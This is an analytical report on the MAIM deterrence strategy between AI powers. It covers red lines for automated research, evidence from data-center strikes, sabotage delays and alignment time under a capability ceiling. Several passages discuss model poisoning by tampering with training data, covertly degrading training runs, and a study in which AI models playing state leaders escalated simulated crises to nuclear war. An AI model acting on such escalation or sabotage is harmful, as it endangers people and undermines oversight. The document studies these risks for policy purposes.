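Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all this would be true of a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. Governments would indeed have poor information either way, but how they respond to it depends partly on their strategy. If they have prepared attacks and promised to carry them out, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage that Mazarr quotes.

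### Defining the red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", or an intelligence recursion. The line is meant to separate autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that developers already do. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it.

Critics fear that a developer could reach superintelligence by small steps, none of which would justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should act if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence. Abecassis adds that waiting until a fleet of automated researchers is deployed means reacting as late as possible, with little margin for error.

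An earlier red line would leave more time to respond but would also rule out more harmless work. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after its initial training with further training or better software tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

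*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over whether red lines for autonomous research are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One participant said that making a line more concrete disconnects it from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another worried that a line drawn too early would hold back beneficial work. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". These opinions are about governance proposals in general, but they apply especially to MAIM, because crossing its line could lead to a missile strike.

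Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they think governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through regular talks.

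The comparison works best for extreme cases. Everyone would recognize the collapse of a national power grid, even if they disagreed about how large a blackout would justify retaliation. AI research has no such obvious extreme until very late. A state may know that fully automating its research would provoke an attack, but not whether its rivals would tolerate 70% automation.

#### A laboratory that goes from 1% to 26%

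Suppose AI leads 1% of a laboratory's research in February and 26% in August, which are roughly Anthropic's figures for 2026. People still supervise the work, so the laboratory hasn't crossed Hendrycks's red line, but a rival has to estimate how soon it will.

If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 90% in about 15 more months. If it keeps growing by the same factor each month, it will take a little over two months. If it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which slows as it approaches 100%, it will take about five and a half months. All three curves fit the February and August figures. A government that believed the shortest estimate might already be preparing an attack, while one that believed the longest might think it had another year to negotiate.

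Late information would make the error worse. If the share has grown by a constant factor each month, a rival whose information is two months old will see about 9% in August, when the true share is 26%.

Setting the red line at, say, 25% of tasks wouldn't help much. The laboratory could appear to stay below it by having people approve more intermediate steps or by changing how it counts tasks. It could also stop publishing the number, which a rival would have little reason to trust anyway because Anthropic's own model graded the work. Going from 24% to 26% also wouldn't be dangerous in itself, since a quarter of the tasks could include much of the routine work and few of the ideas that make models better.

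The number of agents doesn't settle whether the red line has been crossed either. Anthropic's 30,000 agents already far outnumber the "thousands" in Hendrycks's example. The remaining requirement is that the research be fully automated, which depends on how much people direct and check the agents. Satellite photographs of the data center couldn't show how carefully people were reading the results.

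Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign government would have to steal the evidence METR saw.

In this case, MAIM's guidance is clearest for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. A rival could increase its spying, ask for an explanation and warn that it would not tolerate full automation. Its case for an open attack would be weak, since people still supervise the research and the proposal is supposed to permit AI-assisted work. By the time that case became strong, the rival might have only a few months left to act.

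In its essay, MIRI prefers a much earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. These are easier to monitor than how autonomous AI research has become. The drawback is that states would also have to forgo some useful AI, and a threat meant to stop the last stage of development would become a threat against advanced AI in general.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

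A threat is credible if the target believes that the rival is able and willing to carry it out. On ability, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a smaller attack could do enough damage, because AI development depends on a few exposed data centers and fragile supply chains. If sabotage would only delay a project, the target might accept the delay and continue. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI programs but stopped neither.

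Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces the target that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the target with other harm. Denial tends to provoke less escalation, but it only works if failure is very likely. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can make failure that likely, so he expects a state relying on MAIM to threaten harsher punishments, which carry a greater risk of war.

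A state may also be unwilling to carry out sabotage, because the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that ambiguous warnings work. If such warnings work, they also discourage China from carrying out the open cyberattacks that MAIM requires it to threaten.

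Brinkmanship partly solves this problem. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match, but either can make an accident more likely. Likewise, a government that would never choose nuclear war might still sabotage a data center and accept a small risk that the conflict escalates out of control. Covert operations fit this pattern best. They are more believable than missile strikes because the attacker has less to lose, but they also do less to stop the project.

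Threats might fail to prevent escalation even when both sides believe them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the opposing leaders. In a game between two copies of Claude, both sides usually carried out their threats, yet the crisis went nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high credibility, went nuclear on turn 6 but played for 40 turns. The paper concludes that credibility can encourage aggression as well as restraint. Two games between language models are weak evidence about governments, especially since the games differed so much in length, but they are still a counterexample to the assumption that credible threats must produce caution.

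### Does restraint pay?

Deterrence also fails if complying is as bad as being attacked. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. A state might therefore continue its program and hope to avoid the attack.

A simple model shows how this works. Let R be the value to a state of staying below the line, G the value of reaching superintelligence first, M its position after sabotage, and m the chance that sabotage succeeds. The state races if

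(1 − m) × G + m × M > R

If staying below the red line means losing the whole program, restraint is worth the same as being sabotaged (R = M), and racing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. Deterrence is easier if the state can keep a valuable AI industry without crossing the line. With invented values of 40 for restraint (R), 100 for a successful race (G) and 0 for a sabotaged one (M), sabotage must have more than a 60% chance of success to deter the state. If R rises to 70, the threshold falls to 30%. With R back at 40, harsher punishment that lowers M to −100 also gives a threshold of 30%, but it makes the conflict much more destructive if deterrence fails.

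This supports part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. They want to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, so that developers can continue with safer ones. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a determined rival, because the rival would divert resources from research to protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show its intentions.

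Both replies require states to tell dangerous work from permitted work. If they can't, a cautious state may lose its data centers anyway, so it has little reason to be cautious. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence has a fixed value, but leaders might see it as their only way to escape domination. If G is very large, almost any threat is too weak. Abecassis accepts that uncertainty could make leaders more careful, since they would be risking an enormous investment, but he thinks it could just as easily lead them to assume the worst about their rival.

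Mazarr would reward restraint more directly. In his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. They would also monitor each other closely, keep investing in AI and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would be worth starting a war over. His plan looks much better than MAIM if he is right, but promises of restraint would face the commitment problem again if a recursion did produce a sudden lead.

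### Are both sides equally vulnerable?

For MAIM to restrain every state, each must have a valuable AI project that its rivals can damage. Arnold thinks the United States is easier to spy on than China, because American developers have lax security while China's leading companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Many Chinese companies release their models openly, which gives the United States one advantage, though it can learn little from those models about what their developers are working on next.

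The state that is behind also has less to lose. NIPP, a US defense policy institute, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up. Mutual sabotage could help China in this way even if both sides suffered the same physical damage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves mention a more extreme case, in which a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

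Any balance could also change quickly if a state scattered its computing power, hid it or promised massive retaliation for sabotage. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay conceded that these options would attract a state that wanted to escape the arrangement. The commenter suggested that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated and exposed, or threaten to attack any large underground data center during construction. The first proposal requires cooperation, and the second moves the red line from research to construction.

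*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM, favoring resilience that would leave rivals with less to gain from an attack. Mazarr similarly favors dispersing, hiding and defending data centers. These defenses make sense if the main danger is an attack based on a false alarm, but if it is an American bid for dominance that nobody else can stop, rivals would see the defenses as making that danger worse.

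### The positions of Washington and Beijing

Neither government is known to have officially adopted or rejected MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that it can work only if decision-makers already believe in it, and Mazarr sees little sign that they do. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

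The US government's public aim is to win the AI race. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a critical opinion article in Common Dreams, quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". An executive order of November 2025 compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Neither statement mentions MAIM, but both present AI as the kind of contest that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected to provoke sabotage.

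People outside government have called for red lines. Before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, asked the two leaders to agree on strict containment of models that improve themselves. It proposed doing this by treaty, without a threat of sabotage.

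## How long sabotage or an attack would delay an AI project

How much risk a government would take to sabotage a rival's AI project depends partly on how long the sabotage would delay it. A two-week delay would hardly justify risking war, but one of two years could change which country leads. The length of the delay depends on what the attack destroys, how long each part takes to replace, and whether the developer has spares.

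### What an attack can destroy

Data centers and their chips probably take the longest to replace. Construction of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI cluster in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A developer that lost a cluster might rebuild faster if the site and its grid connection survived, but it would have to compete with other developers for new chips. If the attacker also blocked the chip supply, as Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could, the developer might wait years. The rebuilt cluster could have faster chips than the old one.

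An attack can also idle chips without damaging them. Data centers depend on exposed power and cooling equipment outside the server halls (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A developer with spare parts could repair minor damage to this equipment in days or weeks, but a replacement for a large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive when manufacturers have long backlogs.

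A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, are much harder to destroy than the cluster that trained it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer with a copy in another country could run the model again as soon as it had enough working chips. Code can be backed up in the same way. Training data can be far bulkier, so there may be fewer copies of it. An interrupted training run loses only the work done since the last saved version, provided that version was stored somewhere safe.

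Researchers are hard to replace because few people have experience with very large training runs. Israel's ambassador to France said that Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But much of what a frontier developer knows is spread among thousands of current and former employees, and some of it is in published papers. If AI systems do much of the research, a backup copy of the weights also preserves much of the workforce.

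Covert sabotage can delay an AI project without breaking any equipment. If someone secretly degrades a training run for three months and the developer needs another month to find the cause, the developer may have lost four months. It may also have to recheck older results that it no longer trusts.

For a physical attack, a rough estimate is

months of research lost = f × T ÷ 2

Here f is the fraction of compute that the attack destroys and T is the number of months needed to replace it at a steady rate. The formula assumes that research progress is proportional to compute. If an attack destroys all the compute and replacement takes 18 months, the developer loses nine months of research. If it destroys a fifth of the compute and replacement still takes 18 months, the loss is 1.8 months.

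The loss to research could be smaller, because a developer can move chips from its customers to its researchers. A developer that normally uses half its chips to serve customers could lose half its compute and still do research at full speed. It would have to cut off every customer, but a government in a crisis might be willing to cover the lost revenue.

### Osirak, Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes

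The best-known precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted it to start a secret nuclear weapons program. A decade later, Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

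If an attack on an AI project had a similar effect, a secret government project would replace a commercial one that rivals could partly observe. The attacker would delay AI development by some months but lose much of its ability to monitor progress.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but skeptics inside and outside the government noted that Iran had replaced the machines and its enrichment had recovered. Such an attack can cause a longer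 delay than the loss of equipment alone would if engineers spend months looking for the fault, but probably only once, since they will then know what to look for.

Estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes on Iran differ even more. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. In an early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

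These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Rebuilding three large sites could take years, while building a small enrichment line elsewhere might take months. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors could not account for it afterwards, and if it survived, Iran might need little new enrichment.

An estimate for an AI project would be just as ambiguous. A destroyed data center might take two years to reopen, but the developer could regain its old pace of research within six months by renting compute elsewhere. Surviving model weights would help the developer recover, as surviving uranium would help Iran, but the developer could make as many copies of the weights as it liked beforehand.

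### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 war in the Middle East provides the clearest evidence of what military attacks do to large data centers. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases after the United States and Israel attacked it. Some of the drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

AWS groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

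In the United Arab Emirates, drones directly struck two AWS facilities. The first zone lost power at about 4:00 p.m. local time on March 1, according to AWS status messages copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). A second zone began to fail at about 10:00 the next morning. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. It also reported problems at a site in Bahrain after a nearby drone strike.

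AWS's main storage service in the UAE could survive the loss of one zone and kept working normally after the first strike. After the second, many attempts to save or retrieve data failed. Customers also had trouble with virtual servers, databases and the management console. Kahn reported that the failures interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. But Chan described the disruption as localized, unlike earlier AWS software failures that affected users worldwide.

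TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* attributes the failure of standard backup plans to losing two zones at once. The UAE zones failed about 18 hours apart, but that was far too little time to repair the first.

A backup plan of this kind works well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of a disabling accident in a given year and the accidents are unrelated, the chance that at least two zones suffer one in the same year is about 0.03%. In a war, the same enemy can attack all three zones, so this calculation no longer applies.

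#### How long recovery took

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. On March 2 it first expected recovery to take many hours, then at least a day. By the next morning in the Gulf, it warned of a prolonged recovery. On April 30 it expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

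On September 15, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones and that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS was replacing infrastructure in the UAE but gave no completion date.

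The fighting gave Amazon a reason to delay rebuilding, because Iran could hit a rebuilt site again. Lack of money doesn't explain the slow recovery, since Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did, by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach. Kong, a software company, moved almost all of its Middle East service to a backup region within two days of the first errors, but that region was also in the Middle East. By April 2, the service had gone down indefinitely, and Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

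Outage trackers give misleadingly short recovery times. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) lists the Bahrain disruption as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, even though the region was still offline. In September, the database company MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved, but only to tidy up its status page. The same message, in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), says that the problem was continuing.

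#### What happened in Bahrain, and when

Reports disagree about the date and cause of the first damage in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, says that debris from a nearby strike damaged the site on the morning of March 1. AWS's status log, as copied by Pingoru, records the trouble as starting at 8:56 a.m. Bahrain time on March 2 and lists a nearby drone strike as the cause.

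March 2 is the better date. The confusion may arise because AWS uses US Pacific time in many of its messages, and it was still the evening of March 1 on the Pacific coast. Time zones may also explain why RUSI and NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* put the UAE strikes before dawn on March 1, since the first UAE zone lost power at about 4:00 a.m. Pacific time, which was mid-afternoon in the UAE.

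AWS reported a nearby strike. Debris could have caused the damage, but AWS didn't mention any. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site. The damage alone isn't enough to tell whether Fars was right, because a near miss could be a failed attempt to hit the site.

A second AWS zone in Bahrain began having problems on the afternoon of March 23, while the first was still out of service, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log kept by Alkira, a networking company that used AWS. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* also linked this disruption to drones.

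Another strike reportedly followed on April 1. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source who said the strike had damaged AWS's operations. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. AWS later said the disruption that took the whole region offline happened in April.

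Most likely, the first zone failed on March 2, the second began to fail on March 23, and the April 1 strike helped cause the region's complete failure. The strike's role is an inference from the timing, because Amazon has attributed the disruption only to "the ongoing conflict", without naming a particular strike.

#### What Iran claimed

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. On March 31 they threatened to target American technology companies in the region, and on April 2 they claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The evidence for the Oracle strike is the Guards' own statement.

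It isn't clear that the damaged sites were used for any military work. The US military uses AWS, including to run Claude for intelligence analysis. But researchers quoted by NDTV pointed out that US rules generally require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites hosted military workloads, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life in the Gulf.

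On March 11, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces also struck a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited by NDTV. So both sides in the war may have attacked data centers within two weeks of each other.

### Why a superpower's training clusters are different

The Gulf strikes are weak evidence about what would happen if China or the United States attacked the other's training clusters. Iran was already at war, and its targets were within range of cheap drones. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and defenders intercepted most of them. Only four reportedly hit data centers. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. An attack on a cluster deep inside the United States or China would require long-range weapons or agents in the country, and it could start a war between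 nuclear powers.

A single hit might interrupt more work at an AI training cluster than at a commercial cloud site. In a large training run, huge numbers of chips have to exchange results constantly, so damage to one part of a cluster or its network can stop the whole run. A cloud region runs thousands of separate services, and customers can move to another region a few at a time. But an AI developer needs to protect only a small number of valuable files, whereas a cloud company holds data for customers who may have no other copy.

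Even the six months without recovery are hard to apply to a superpower's AI project. AWS could send its Gulf customers elsewhere and wait for the war to end. A superpower that considered AI vital to its survival would probably rebuild much faster, perhaps by taking chips from other users. But if a rival attacked several large clusters at once, it might also have far more to replace and no unused cluster of the same size to rent.

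Some of this evidence applies to AI projects. Data centers are large and hard to hide, and according to Chan their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. The strike near the Bahrain site shows that an attacker can cause serious damage without a direct hit. AWS's early forecasts are also a reason to doubt any delay estimate issued in the first days after an attack, including the victim's own.

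### Dispersal, backups and hardening

A developer can reduce the delay by spreading its compute across more sites. In the earlier example, destroying all of the compute delays research by nine months. If the developer divides the same compute equally among ten distant sites and an attacker disables two, the delay falls to 1.8 months. The attacker would have to disable all ten to cause the full nine-month delay.

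Dispersal makes training harder, though. Chips in different cities exchange data more slowly than chips in the same building, so developers have to change their training methods or accept slower training. Copies of a finished model are much easier to disperse, because each can work mostly by itself. Automated research that consists largely of running such copies could therefore survive an attack better than a single huge training run.

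Backups protect files and are cheap compared with data centers. They have to be far enough away that the same war doesn't reach them, as Kong found. They also have to be stored where someone who breaks into the main system can't alter them. Each additional copy of the weights gives spies another chance to steal them, so protecting against bombing may make theft easier.

The UAE is redesigning its largest AI project to make it less vulnerable to attack. The five-gigawatt campus, originally planned to cover 26 square kilometers, will probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. Officials are considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Other likely measures include interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.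 G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The sources expected the first phase to continue with some modifications.

These plans somewhat weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that owners can't easily put frontier data centers underground. Data centers already exist in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. But a gigawatt cluster would be much harder to bury because of the heat it produces, and any cooling equipment left on the surface would be exposed to attack. Concrete and interceptors would still make an attack more expensive and less certain to work.

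Hardening reduces f, the fraction that an attack destroys, but has little effect on T, the time needed to replace what was destroyed. To reduce T, a developer needs spare equipment, reserved chips or an agreement to use someone else's data center. Keeping chips idle for an emergency takes them away from research, which is a greater loss when compute is scarce.

### When cyber defense leaves only strikes

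AI can help developers find flaws in their software before an attacker does, watch their networks for intruders and check training runs for tampering. If these defenses work, a covert attack is less likely to succeed, and the developer will notice a successful one sooner. In the earlier example of a degraded training run, finding the tampering after a week instead of three months would cut the delay from four months to about five weeks if the investigation still took a month. These gains aren't guaranteed, because attackers can use AI too and good software doesn't stop a bribed employee.

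Strong cyber defense could also make the conflict more dangerous. If a rival can't quietly sabotage a project or steal its weights to catch up, it can stop the project only by physical attack, which carries a much greater risk of war. A rival that fears the leader's success enough may launch a missile strike where it would otherwise have chosen a cyberattack.

Whether a rival would attack openly depends mostly on the kind of war it expects in return. In the earlier numerical example, fear of nuclear war deterred an open attack but not covert sabotage. If cyber defense blocks sabotage, a rival in that position does nothing. But a rival that thinks it can destroy a few data centers and keep the fighting limited may attack openly.

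## Whether mutual sabotage would give alignment research more time

Fear of sabotage could give alignment researchers more time even if nobody carried out an attack. Developers might stop short of the level of AI that would provoke a rival and use the systems they already had to work on alignment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope for a stalemate of this kind, which would postpone superintelligence. The delay would help alignment research only if progress stalled at the right level and developers put enough of their AI labor into that research.

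### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls such a stalemate "Threat of Sabotage". Some sabotage may take place, but the threat alone could impose an involuntary ceiling on AI capabilities.

Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely or stable this regime is. They think its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the "breakout time", which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the tolerated level. The ceiling holds only if

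time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a government needs four months to discover a forbidden project and two more to disrupt it. The ceiling can then hold only if breakout takes more than six months. States could detect projects sooner by accepting more monitoring, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did when they allowed reconnaissance flights over their territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their own ships.

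Developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a developer could aim for that.

Barnett and Scher judge the risk of losing control of AI to be medium under a regime of mutual sabotage, and high if companies continue with little regulation or if the US government races for dominance. But they judge the risk of war under mutual sabotage to be high, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt, for which they judge both risks to be low.

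They also point out that a balance of power wouldn't remove the danger of misaligned AI. The United States and China could convince each other that neither sought domination and still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons. The rest of the argument also assumes that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, which is doubtful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is pessimistic about that.

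### How much AI labor a ceiling can cost

In the baseline for the formula for usable alignment work, a 12-month window with 100 units of AI research labor a month yields 60 units. Suppose a ceiling doubles the window to 24 months, but weaker models and fewer chips reduce the labor to 60 units a month. If alignment still gets a tenth of the labor and half of the results are sound, the total is

24 × 60 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 72 units

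If the labor falls to 40 units a month instead, the total is

24 × 40 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 48 units

So a longer window can produce more alignment work or less. When the share and the sound fraction stay the same, the ceiling increases the total if

(new months ÷ old months) × (new monthly labor ÷ old monthly labor) > 1

A ceiling that doubles the time available for alignment research increases total research labor only if it preserves more than half of the monthly labor. If it triples the time, it has to preserve more than a third.

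Some measures that would stabilize the capability ceiling also make alignment research harder. Dismantling a data center lengthens the breakout time, but it also removes chips that could have run automated alignment researchers. Better monitoring would help stabilize the ceiling without removing chips.

Even in the favorable case, the gain is small, and the total drops from 72 back to 60 if any one term falls by a sixth. That would happen if the window lasted 20 months instead of 24, alignment's share fell from 10% to 8.3%, or the sound fraction fell from 0.5 to about 0.42.

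The share of resources going to alignment research could easily fall. Safety research competes with other work for compute, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer held back by the threat of sabotage might have less compute. The developer might also spend more on protecting itself, and could take the money and staff from alignment research as well as from capability research.

The share of AI labor spent on alignment could also rise, since developers that can't use that labor to build stronger systems would have more to spare. If they gave alignment 30%, even the case with 40 units of labor a month would yield 144 units of alignment labor, more than twice the baseline. But a ceiling doesn't make them do this, and they could use the spare chips to serve more customers.

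### A ceiling that is too low

These calculations assume that AI under the ceiling can do useful alignment research. Carlsmith argues that if developers can hold back for only a limited time, they gain more by holding back inside the sweet spot than before it. During an earlier pause, they don't yet have the AI labor that could make the greatest difference.

Suppose the ceiling is so low that AI provides only 5 useful units of labor a month. Then 24 months yield 6 units of alignment work, and reaching the baseline of 60 would take 20 years. A ceiling this low mostly postpones the alignment window. If developers still have their original 12 months when the ceiling lifts, the two-year delay will have raised the total from 60 to 66.

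Fear of a breakout tends to lower the ceiling on AI capabilities to about the level where AI can automate research. Barnett and Scher warn that if systems able to automate AI research already exist, a country might break out very quickly even with limited compute. States might therefore have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify. But many of the same systems would be the best automated alignment researchers, since much alignment research resembles other machine learning research. A rival therefore has reason to want them deleted at about the point where Carlsmith would start relying on them.

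AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments people make against slowing down. One is that safety work is probably better when researchers do it just before building dangerous AI, so the best plan might be to get as close as possible and then stop. But a government that fears its rival's AI is unlikely to let the rival get that close.

Carlsmith notes that stopping early could also make later restraint easier, because states would have practiced coordinating and started to build the infrastructure for it. He also thinks people are right to be skeptical of anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment. A low capability ceiling could therefore help states prepare for a better-placed one, though it would add little AI alignment work by itself.

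### Hidden projects and better algorithms

If a hidden project's AI becomes uncontrollable, it can leave no one more time for alignment research and endanger even the developers that stayed below the capability ceiling. The project may also have few alignment researchers and no outside reviewers, since each additional person who knows about it could reveal it.

Barnett and Scher suggest that governments start tracking all AI chips before anyone can build a secret data center. They also suggest an international ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Both measures would bring the involuntary ceiling closer to a negotiated limit.

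Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose rivals watch every site with at least 50,000 chips, and training a forbidden system takes 100,000. If better algorithms halve that number each year, the system needs 50,000 chips after one year and 25,000 after two, so a developer could train it at an unwatched site during the second year. A developer may need even fewer chips if an existing model can reach the forbidden level with a little more training, and Barnett and Scher think rivals could find such training very difficult to detect or stop.

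Each attack may also use up a method of sabotage, because the target can repair the weakness that made it possible. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that usable methods eventually run out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that deterrence could buy time for technical work but would probably be temporary, since both hardware and algorithms keep improving.

### Secrecy and damaged research

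Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing encourages secrecy because developers don't want competitors to copy their ideas. The threat of sabotage gives developers another reason for secrecy, since a rival government could learn from a published result that a laboratory is close to the capability level that would provoke an attack. Alignment papers are especially likely to reveal this, because researchers often have to explain why a safety method matters by describing what the model could do without it.

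If developers stop publishing, they will repeat each other's work and outsiders will catch fewer mistakes. If this lowers the sound fraction from 0.5 to 0.4, the favorable case would yield about 58 units instead of 72, slightly below the baseline.

An attack can also damage the research itself. Barnett and Scher's escalation ladder includes model poisoning, in which an attacker secretly corrupts a model, for example by tampering with its training data. The MIRI essay notes that developers can return to a version saved before the sabotage, which limits the loss. But alignment researchers may already have spent months studying the corrupted model. When they discover the tampering, they won't know which odd behaviors came from ordinary training and which the attacker introduced. They might have to repeat every experiment they ran on that model.

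If they lost four of the 24 months this way, the total would be 20 × 60 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 60 units, the same as with no ceiling. Backups of the weights wouldn't prevent this loss, though separate backups of the experimental records would help researchers work out which results to discard.

### How alignment work can look like capability work

The best thing developers could do under a ceiling is put most of their AI researchers to work on alignment, but a rival's spies might mistake this for a breakout. An automated alignment project could consist of thousands of AI agents that plan experiments, train models and test the results, using the same buildings, chips and electricity as capability research. From a distance, it would be hard to distinguish from the autonomous fleet that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter.

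Stolen documents wouldn't always clear up the confusion. Some alignment researchers deliberately train models to have bad aims, so they can study how such aims arise and whether their tests detect them. Others measure whether a model can deceive people or carry out a cyberattack. A spy who saw these projects without their context could think the laboratory was building a weapon.

Some work advances both alignment and capabilities. A training method that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably also makes it a better AI researcher. Carlsmith lists faster capability progress among the possible side effects of using AI for safety.

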